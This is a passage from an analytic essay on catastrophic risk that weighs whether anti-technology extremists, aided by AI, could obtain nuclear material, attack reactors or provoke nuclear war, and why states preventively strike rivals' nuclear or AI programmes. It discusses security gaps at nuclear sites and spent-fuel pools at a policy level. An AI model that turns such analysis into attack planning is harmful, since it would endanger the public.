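Fear of surveillance could be a stronger deterrent than principle, especially for anarchists. They might reasonably expect an AI company to report them. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five cases. But anarchists could instead run a model on their own computers, as the Islamic State supporter advised. CSIS found 368,944 text-generating models available for download on a single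 website in May 2026.

The five cases involved trained scientists whose research could support a weapon, which doesn't prove that any of them wanted one. The cases do show that experts also find AI useful for such work, so its effect isn't limited to the disturbed loner Amodei describes. A disillusioned biologist already has the bench skills that the novices lacked and might need help only with an unfamiliar part of the work. Such a person needn't hate technology in general, and could use AI at work every day before coming to believe that AI, or the society that built it, had to be destroyed.

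## Whether such a group could cause a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war

Unlike an engineered disease, a nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An AI model can correct mistakes in someone's plan, but it can't supply this material. Opponents of technology who wanted a nuclear explosion would have to steal a bomb or the material for one. They could also scatter radioactive material, attack a nuclear plant, or try to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. Writers often call all of these nuclear terrorism, but only a bomb or a war could kill on the scale that the claim is about.

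### Getting a bomb or the material for one

The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study for the US Congress, concludes that terrorists could get a bomb or its material only if a state helped them, lost control of its stocks or collapsed. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) that even a like-minded government would hesitate to give terrorists a bomb, because they might use it on a target the government didn't approve of, or on the government itself. He also thought that no finished bombs had been left where terrorists could easily steal them. Governments guard them closely, keep some in pieces, and fit others with devices that wreck the bomb if someone tampers with it.

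Most experts therefore expect that terrorists would have to build a crude bomb from stolen fissile material. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, or roughly one part in 19,000 of today's highly enriched uranium stock, so enough for a bomb could be stolen even if 99.99 percent of the stock were secure.

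International safeguards or monitoring cover only about 8 tonnes of the uranium and 165 tonnes of the plutonium. Safeguards are mainly checks that a government isn't secretly diverting civilian material to weapons, and they don't provide the guards and fences that protect against theft. Uranium inside an American warhead is outside safeguards but may be much harder to steal than safeguarded uranium at a research reactor.

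Efforts to shrink the stocks have largely stopped. According to IPFM, the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry, and Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. Security may also have slipped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, publishes an index that scores countries on how well they protect such material. In *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*, which presents the 2023 results, the median score of countries that hold weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history.

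Bunn and Roth (2017) counted about 20 seizures of stolen weapons-usable nuclear material in a quarter of a century. Most involved far less than a bomb would need, though some thefts may have gone undetected. Bunn and Roth also wrote that at least two terrorist groups had made significant efforts to get a bomb. The two usually named are Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to obtain uranium and a Russian warhead, and al-Qaeda.

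Mueller considers even al-Qaeda's effort feeble. The story that it tried to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993 comes from a defector who had stolen money from the group. Two Pakistani nuclear scientists reportedly talked with Osama bin Laden in August 2001, but they gave him no material or specific plans and were not experts in bomb design. A computer al-Qaeda left in Afghanistan showed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for research on all weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical ones.

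Guards have not always kept intruders out of nuclear sites. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African site that stored highly enriched uranium, and shot an employee before escaping. They didn't reach the uranium, and their motive is still unknown. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee to protest against nuclear weapons. They painted slogans on a building that held much of America's weapons uranium, enough for thousands of bombs. Security should have stopped them before they got that close, though they would still have had to get through the building's fortified walls to reach the uranium.

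### The argument over the odds

The most alarmed specialists start from the amount of material and the consequences of losing any. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. An article from NDU Press (2018) sets out similar reasoning by the investor Warren Buffett, who refused to let his companies insure against such an attack. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent every year for 50 years, the chance of at least one is

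1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the annual risk is 10 percent and stays there for half a century. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the 25 years after September 2001 would have been 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. The world may have been lucky, but it is more likely that the risk was lower than 10 percent. Allison's supporters can reply that governments reduced it, partly by helping Russia to secure its nuclear stocks after the Soviet collapse. This is a reasonable defence of those programmes, but if they did reduce the risk, it wasn't constant.

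Mueller counts 20 obstacles the terrorists would face and multiplies the chances of overcoming each. Among other things, they would have to corrupt insiders without being betrayed or cheated, smuggle the material across borders while the police hunted for it, keep a skilled team and a workshop secret for months, and get the finished bomb to its target. The first two rows of the table are his, and the others show what happens if the assumptions change.

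| Obstacles | Chance of overcoming each | Chance of overcoming all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 87 |
| 10 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 9 |

The last row is a calculation by Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*. He used it to show how far the answer could move in the other direction. Mueller said he chose 50 percent to favour the terrorists heavily, and that one in three was somewhat more realistic. But nobody has measured any of these chances. The number of obstacles is also partly arbitrary, since "smuggle it out of the country" can be counted as one step or four.

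Using the same figure throughout also hides differences between groups. Suppose one group in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of overcoming each of the 20 obstacles, while the rest have almost no chance of finishing. The capable group would succeed about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so the average across all the groups would be about 1 in 8,000. That is more than a hundred times Mueller's more generous figure, and nearly all of it comes from the one capable group. A group that has already overcome ten obstacles is probably unusual too, so it has better odds at the eleventh than an average group.

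Mueller's figures are also chances per attempt, whereas Buffett's is a chance per year, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, no plausible number of attempts would account for a difference this large.

The two sides also disagree about how hard a bomb is to build. Mueller quotes two physicists at a Swiss government laboratory who concluded that building one "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group", and a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos who called the idea "farfetched at best". Bunn and Roth reply that terrorists wouldn't need the safe, reliable weapon that an army wants, and that numerous government studies found that a sophisticated group with the material could plausibly build a crude one. But they call a terrorist nuclear bomb a low-probability event. In 2022 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still considered the chance of terrorists acquiring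 one "vanishingly low".

Nobody can tell from Mueller's multiplication whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. His list of obstacles is more useful than his final figure, especially for judging what opponents of technology could do. A small cell of eco-extremists has none of al-Qaeda's money or smuggling contacts, and every extra accomplice might go to the police, as two of RISE's recruits did. AI could replace some of the technical advisers but would help much less with bribing guards.

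### Scattering radioactive material

A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material, and a hidden radioactive source can expose passers-by without an explosion. Hospitals and industry use suitable radioactive materials, so the National Academies consider a dirty bomb more likely than a nuclear bomb, with a far lower risk to life. The main effects would be fear and economic damage. Feltes (2021), in *CBRN Threats, Counter-Terrorism, and Collective Moral Responsibility*, writes that americium, a radioactive metal found in many smoke detectors, could do little physical harm in terrorists' hands but might still serve their aims by frightening people.

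No terrorist is known to have set off a dirty bomb. Chechen separatists came closest in 1995, when they buried a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it. They got publicity but did not disperse the caesium. Strong radioactive sources are also dangerous to the people who handle them. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened a machine from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, and four people died of radiation exposure. More than 100,000 others came forward for screening, which suggests that a dirty bomb could frighten far more people than it harmed.

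The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside proper control between 1993 and 2025. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. The agency linked 359 of the incidents, nearly 8 percent, to likely trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). It judged 68 percent unconnected with either and couldn't determine the intent behind the rest. The share linked to likely trafficking or malicious use was lower in 2024, the most recent year with a detailed breakdown, when the agency counted three such cases among 147 incidents (IAEA, 2025). These figures depend on what governments choose to report, and most of the incidents involve material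 that could not fuel a nuclear explosion.

A dirty bomb is a poor weapon for someone who wants industrial society to collapse. It might close part of a city for months, as a large chemical spill could. It would better suit someone who wanted to turn the public against nuclear power, although using it would cause the kind of contamination that person claimed to fear.

### The rockets fired at Superphénix

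On the night of 18 January 1982, someone fired five anti-tank rockets across the Rhône at Superphénix, a nuclear reactor under construction at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon. Four hit the structure, but nobody was hurt. One left a hole 14 inches deep in a concrete containment wall 42 inches thick, according to Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982). Global Chance (2008), a French group critical of the nuclear industry, puts the damage at about 100,000 francs, or €15,000.

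Superphénix was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that can make more plutonium than it uses. Opponents feared its liquid sodium coolant and its plutonium. A demonstrator had died there in 1977 when police fired grenades at a protest. After the attack, an anonymous caller said that a "pacifist-ecologist" had carried it out. He said the aim was to slow construction, "to make people think", and to reopen the national debate on nuclear power.

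More than 20 years later, Chaïm Nissim, an engineer who had since served in Geneva's cantonal parliament for the Green Party, confessed to being one of the attackers. He wrote in a book that they had obtained the launcher from the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, through Belgian militants. He had hoped to hit an important component and believed he had missed it by a metre. He considered the attack non-violent because he had taken precautions to avoid hitting anyone. The plant's manager disagreed, saying about 20 people were working on the site and one rocket had landed 20 metres from a worker.

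Nissim evidently didn't want mass death. In a late memoir, published with a portrait of him in Jansen's *Chaïm Nissim, un écologiste insoumis* (2018), he wrote that he had always known he must save the world. Someone with that belief and a rocket launcher could have been much more dangerous, but Nissim wanted to prevent a nuclear disaster and so had every reason not to cause one. The reactor was two years from completion and held no fuel, so officials said there was no danger of a leak, as The Press reported in *Russian rockets hit plant* (1982). ETA's bombs at Lemóniz also struck a reactor without fuel. People who oppose a plant have most to gain from attacking it before it opens, when an attack can't spread radiation.

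The attack achieved very little. The reactor started up in 1985, but leaks, breakdowns and licensing disputes kept it shut for more than half of the next 11 years (Schneider 2009, *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*). In December 1990 heavy snow brought down the roof of its turbine hall, causing more visible damage than the rockets had. Swiss and French opponents challenged its operating licence in court, and France's highest administrative court annulled the licence in 1991 and its replacement in 1997. The Greens then entered a coalition government that closed the reactor permanently.

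This weakens the argument that a blocked campaign justifies violence. The campaign did look blocked in 1982. President Mitterrand had promised a referendum on nuclear power and not held one, and one activist complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *French antinuclear groups feel betrayed by President Mitterrand* that France didn't even have public hearings. Her organisation called the rockets "too close to terrorism" but sympathised with the motive. Yet within 16 years lawsuits and elections had helped to shut the reactor down, which the rockets had failed to do, although the reactor's poor performance made it easier to close.

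An attack on a working plant could be far worse. French officials accepted after September 2001 that an airliner crashing into a pool of spent fuel could release up to a tenth of the radioactive material in the fuel. Global Chance calculates that releasing 1.5 percent of one pool's caesium would match the release from Chernobyl. This would not be a nuclear explosion, and most of the harm would come slowly, through cancers and abandoned land. Security officials also worry about sabotage by employees. In August 2014 someone drained the oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, which shut the reactor down for about four months and cost well over $100 million. Investigators have never publicly identified a culprit. The sabotage did thousands of times as much financial damage as Nissim's rockets but released no radiation.

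### Provoking a war between states

A group with no uranium and no reactor to attack could still try to provoke a nuclear war between states. It would need to carry out an attack that one nuclear-armed state blamed on another, or deceive one of them into expecting an attack. The National Academies warn that some extremists, including accelerationists in the United States and apocalyptic groups such as the Islamic State, "actively court retaliation to spark a wider war". The threat of retaliation, which frightens other groups, could encourage these extremists because retaliation is what they want. No opponent of technology is known to have tried to provoke a nuclear war.

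Terrorists have brought nuclear-armed states close to war. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed hundreds of thousands of troops on their border and kept them there for most of a year. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and about two weeks later India bombed targets in Pakistan, starting four days of fighting. Both times, India accused Pakistan of sheltering or supporting the attackers, and Pakistan denied involvement. Neither country used nuclear weapons in either crisis. The terrorists were able to start a confrontation but could not control how far the two governments would escalate it.

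False attribution is the main concern because it gives a leader a reason to escalate. Suppose an explosion destroys a military base, and investigators find evidence that is five times as likely to turn up if a rival state was responsible as if it wasn't. In calm times, the leader might start out thinking there was a 1 percent chance that the rival was responsible, and the evidence would raise that to about 5 percent. In a crisis, the leader might start at 50 percent, and the same evidence would raise that to 83 percent. Forged evidence that a leader would dismiss in calm times could therefore be convincing in a crisis.

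During the attack on Mumbai in November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who was then in a Pakistani prison. If *Dawn* was right, a prisoner with a phone helped put a nuclear-armed state's air force on alert. The caller had to imitate the minister himself, but AI can now copy a particular person's voice.

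Governments can usually work out who was responsible if they wait. The National Academies describe attribution and retribution after a nuclear attack as nearly certain, but tracing the material could take days or weeks, and frightened leaders may not wait that long. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which ended the official declarations about those forces. Each side now has less reliable information about the other, though this doesn't by itself make a forged clue more convincing.

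A deliberate provocation would still be a very uncertain way to start a nuclear war. The group would have to act during a serious crisis and stay hidden long enough for the deception to work, and the leaders it deceived would have strong reasons to avoid a war that could kill them. An accidental provocation requires less, because the group wouldn't have to want a war or even know that it had alarmed anyone. Arsonists who burn power and communication lines already cause disruption that officials can't immediately explain, and in a military standoff a government might mistake the damage for the start of a rival's attack.

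## Why a state might attack a rival's technology programme

Governments have also attacked other countries' technology deliberately, sometimes after years of discussion. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States joined it in Iran in 2025. These attacks, and others that governments considered and rejected, are the best evidence on N2, the premise that a government judges force better than waiting. Political scientists have explained why a government might make that judgement without anyone being reckless or mistaken.

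### The promise a rising state can't make

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so there is nearly always a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains why governments may still fail to agree on one. One reason is that a state can't rely on a rival that is getting stronger to keep a deal. The rival can offer generous terms today, but no court or police force will stop it from demanding better ones once it is stronger. The declining state can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has the advantage.

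Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Neither government has misjudged the other in this account. They may agree about how strong each of them is, and both may want to avoid a war. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much of the Gulf's oil, it could have bargained hard over the price.

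Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in power has to be. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and let *d* be the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers war when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a state has reason to attack only if its rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to justify attacking, because the chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. The shift also has to be fast. A state that grows slowly can buy off its rival with a series of small concessions, but a new weapon might change the balance of power within a few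 years.

Powell shows that the same reasoning applies to pre-emptive strikes. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and the winner of a war keeps both. If A fights this year, it has a 0.9 chance of winning. B is building a new weapon that will cut A's chance to 0.1 next year. War costs A 0.2 and B 0.1. For A, fighting now is worth

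0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6.

If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year B could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it won't accept less than 0.8, which leaves A at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A over the two years, so A fights.

B can expect only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the war. Both would be better off if B gave A all of this year's prize and 0.7 of next year's, but A has no reason to believe that B will hand over the 0.7 when the time comes.

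Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the decision:

| Assumption | Value to A of fighting now | Most A can get by waiting | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 1.2 | Fight |
| A's chance of winning now is only 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Wait |
| B can retaliate, so war costs A 2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | Wait |
| B accepts limits that keep A's chance next year at 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Wait |

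When retaliation would harm A as much as both prizes together would benefit it, fighting is worse for A than giving up both prizes without a war. The limits on B illustrate Fearon's suggestion that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. Arms-control agreements with inspections rely on much the same idea.

The example also assumes that a victory is final, but bombing a factory doesn't stop anyone from building another. If A wins and B recovers in time, A gets only 1.2, made up of this year's prize and 0.2 of next year's. Let *r* be the chance that B doesn't recover. Fighting is then worth

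0.9 × [2*r* + 1.2(1 − *r*)] − 0.2,

which is more than 1.2 only if *r* is above about 0.44. So even a state that is 90 percent sure of winning should wait if it expects its rival to rebuild.

### Iraq

In the 1970s France agreed to build Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors visited the site, and French technicians worked there. Even so, Israel's leaders believed Saddam Hussein meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. They had good reason to distrust him, but many foreign specialists thought the French would notice if he tried.

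On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Iraq was at war with Iran and in no position to retaliate. The heads of Mossad and of military intelligence had opposed an attack, but two deadlines seem to have persuaded Menachem Begin, the prime minister, to order it. Once the reactor was running, bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election at the end of the month, and feared that his opponent would never order the attack. The first deadline fits the theory, since an attack was about to become much harder, but the second doesn't, because the theory treats a state as a single decision-maker whose interests don't change with its prime minister.

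The raid ended the Osirak project, but Saddam then set up a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, whose staff grew from several hundred to several thousand. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack had turned a drifting effort into a determined one. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked Israel for the raid. Both sides could be right, because Israel closed off one route to a bomb but gave Saddam a stronger reason to look for another. The 1991 war and years of intrusive inspections finally ended the programme.

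In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear programme and still had biological and chemical weapons. American investigators later concluded that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and they found no stockpiles of the other weapons. So a government can fight a preventive war over a technology its rival doesn't have. Such a mistake matters in the worked example because, if B had no new weapon coming, A's chance of winning would stay at 0.9 and A could get as much as 2 by waiting.

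### Syria

In 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed the inside of a building in Syria's eastern desert that looked like a North Korean type of reactor. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. President George W. Bush, who had invaded Iraq four years earlier on bad intelligence, preferred diplomacy. Israel bombed the building on 6 September.

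The two allies had nearly the same information and reached opposite decisions, presumably because Israel was much closer to Syria and much more afraid of it. Israel said nothing in public about the raid for more than ten years. This helped Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, act as though nothing important had happened, and he didn't retaliate. Syria cleared away the ruins, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

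As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, so this attack achieved more of its purpose than the one on Osirak. The target was unusually easy because Syria depended on foreign help, had put its main effort into one building above ground, and hadn't started the reactor.

### Iran

Iran has its own nuclear engineers and has spread its nuclear plants across many sites, some deep underground. It has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Its opponents first tried methods short of open war. Around 2010, a computer worm named Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

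In 2015 Iran accepted limits like those that avoid war in the worked example. It sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and opened its plants to closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. The stronger state left this deal first, whereas in Fearon's account a deal fails because the rising state can't be trusted to keep it.

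By June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That is a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that they didn't think Iran was building a weapon. Israel's government argued that Iran could build one within months. Both assessments could be true, because a government can be close to a bomb without having decided to make one, but they support quite different policies.

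Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Israel's defence minister called the operation pre-emptive. It was preventive in the terms used here, because there was no public evidence that Iran was about to attack. Israel probably acted when it did largely because it had a good opportunity. In 2024 it had damaged Iran's air defences and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had counted on to retaliate. Israel's chance of success was therefore unusually high and its likely losses unusually low. Iranian missiles still killed about 30 people in Israel, and official Iranian figures put deaths from the strikes in Iran at more than 1,000.

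American officials gave very different accounts of what the bombing had achieved. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports a classified assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the bombing had set the programme back by "maybe a few months". It also quotes Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, as saying that Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. These estimates partly concern different things, since Iran would need much longer to rebuild three large plants than to make one bomb from uranium that survived the attack.

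The bombing also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. On 12 June Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and cancelled the agreement in November. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), published the following November, reports that inspectors still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

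On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran. Trump later said the "one primary reason" he was fighting was that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. Most of the early strikes hit conventional military targets, but Israel also hit several important nuclear sites. The IAEA found damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, a working nuclear power station. A direct hit on the reactor could have spread radiation over a wide area, whereas Osirak and the Syrian reactor had not started up when Israel bombed them.

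The Express Tribune (2026) reports that after two months of war, American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb were broadly unchanged. Estimates made after the 2025 strikes had put the time at up to a year. The newspaper suggests that a longer delay might require destroying or removing Iran's enriched uranium.

The attacks also appear to have done lasting damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, found that wrecked facilities and the deaths of key personnel had seriously set back Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, 2026). In October, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

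But Iran may no longer need all of those sites. *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (Jacobson, 2026) reports the Harvard nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn's view that the surviving uranium was enough for a dozen or more weapons over time. Richard Nephew of Columbia University thought that Iran could probably build a bomb in a couple of years even if it had to start from scratch. Bunn also thought that Iran's leaders probably wanted a bomb more than ever, because two countries had attacked them twice in a year. Outsiders can't observe the leaders' motives, so he may be wrong, but Saddam's reaction to the bombing of Osirak is a worrying precedent.

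The attacks have delayed Iran's nuclear programme but have not settled the dispute. In June 2026 American officials said that a preliminary deal would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The 60-day memorandum expired on 17 August. On 20 November Ravid reported in *Scoop* (2026) that a flurry of meetings and calls had not yet brought significant progress.

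Powell describes another reason for war that may fit Iran better than the worked example does. A state may attack because it expects deterring a rival indefinitely to be a greater burden than trying to remove the threat. Israel might have preferred one dangerous operation to decades of deterring Iran. But if it has to attack again whenever Iran rebuilds, it must fight repeated wars and still deter Iran between them.

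### Attacks that governments decided against

In several cases, governments have considered attacking a rival's programme and decided against it, and some of these cases fitted the theory at least as well as Osirak. Looking only at the reactors that were bombed would therefore overstate how often fear of a rival's technology leads to force.

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it caught up. Others argued for this after the first Soviet test, while the American arsenal was still much larger. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, rejected the idea. It argued that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1954 President Eisenhower told reporters that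 he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

The Americans next considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, listed ways to stop it, which ranged from sabotage and blockade to bombing and included using a tactical nuclear weapon. In July President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. China tested one a month later.

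American officials had good photographs of some Chinese sites, but they expected the first bomb to use plutonium and it used enriched uranium, so they might have bombed the wrong plant. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had also argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia. In Powell's terms, he thought Δ was too small to justify a war. His argument looks good in hindsight, because China has had nuclear weapons for more than 60 years and has never used one in war.

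In August 1969, five months after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a border island, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had wanted to use nuclear weapons against China on a large scale. The Nixon administration made it known that it opposed an attack. China also had a few nuclear weapons by then and an enormous army, so Soviet leaders could not count on a short or easy war. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport, and border talks followed. The Soviet hints of an attack may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate.

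Even a country without nuclear weapons can deter an attack by threatening heavy retaliation. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb North Korea's plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. American planners thought the bombing itself would probably succeed, but North Korea had thousands of artillery guns within reach of Seoul. The president's commanders estimated that a full war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and an agreement that October froze the plutonium programme for eight years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The decision not to attack therefore had a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the risk of a war that might have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

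India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Pakistan could have attacked Indian nuclear sites in return, including one beside Mumbai. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they still exchange lists of them every January. The agreement has survived several military crises, perhaps because each side can enforce it by threatening to attack the other's reactors.

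Israel and the United States attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons and limited means of retaliating. The Soviet Union held back from attacking China, which had a few nuclear bombs and a huge army. This fits the theory, though there are too few examples to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of other differences between the cases. The same logic gives governments a dangerous incentive to hurry. The attacker wants to strike before its rival can retaliate, and the rival wants to gain that ability quickly and in secret.

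In these disputes, officials in both Washington and Moscow considered using nuclear weapons to stop a rival's programme. None of the disputes ended in nuclear use, so they are not examples of N3, the premise that the conflict reaches nuclear or biological weapons.

### Fear of the rival, not of the technology

None of these governments wanted to rid the world of nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons when they considered attacking China. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons before it bombed Osirak. It had built its main reactor with help from France, which later supplied Iraq. In 1943 Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain blew up equipment that Germany needed for its nuclear research. The British and Americans wanted the bomb themselves and feared Germany would get it first.

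China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed American leaders more than France's had in 1960, which suggests that they were worried about who owned the technology rather than the technology itself. They disliked France's programme but didn't plan to bomb it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps also found that the owner mattered. In their study of attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had already fought the other country, when it was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policies.

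Governments sometimes object even when an ally seeks nuclear weapons. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States, while keeping its own arsenal, pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret nuclear weapons programmes. It could do this without military force because both countries relied on American protection.

A government that fears a rival can feel safer if it gets the technology first, or if a friendlier government takes power in the rival country. Neither would reassure a government that thought the technology dangerous in anyone's hands. Such a government would also have to stop its allies and its own laboratories. None of the nuclear cases is a close precedent for attacking a foreign AI project for that reason.

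## Whether a state would go to war, or use nuclear weapons, over AI

A government might attack a foreign AI project because it feared the rival, as in the nuclear cases, or because it feared the technology in anyone's hands. Most strategists who write about AI and war focus on rivalry. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of using force to prevent AI from causing human extinction. As far as anyone knows, no government has yet attacked another's AI programme for either reason, so the evidence is mostly theory and exercises.

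### Why AI might tempt a government to attack

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI that vastly exceeds them at nearly all tasks. Strategists worry that one country could build a system as good as its best scientists and run a huge number of copies. Some copies would design better AI, extending the country's lead, while others designed weapons, until the country could dictate terms to everyone else.

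*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines what strategists call a *decisive strategic advantage* as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state that expected a rival to gain this advantage would face about the most severe version of Fearon's commitment problem anyone has proposed.

Before choosing force, the rival's leaders would have to believe that the other state's AI advantage would be decisive and lasting, and would arrive too quickly for them to catch up. They would have to believe that it threatened their nuclear deterrent, which otherwise protects them from conquest. They would also have to think an attack could succeed without causing a war as bad as the defeat they feared.

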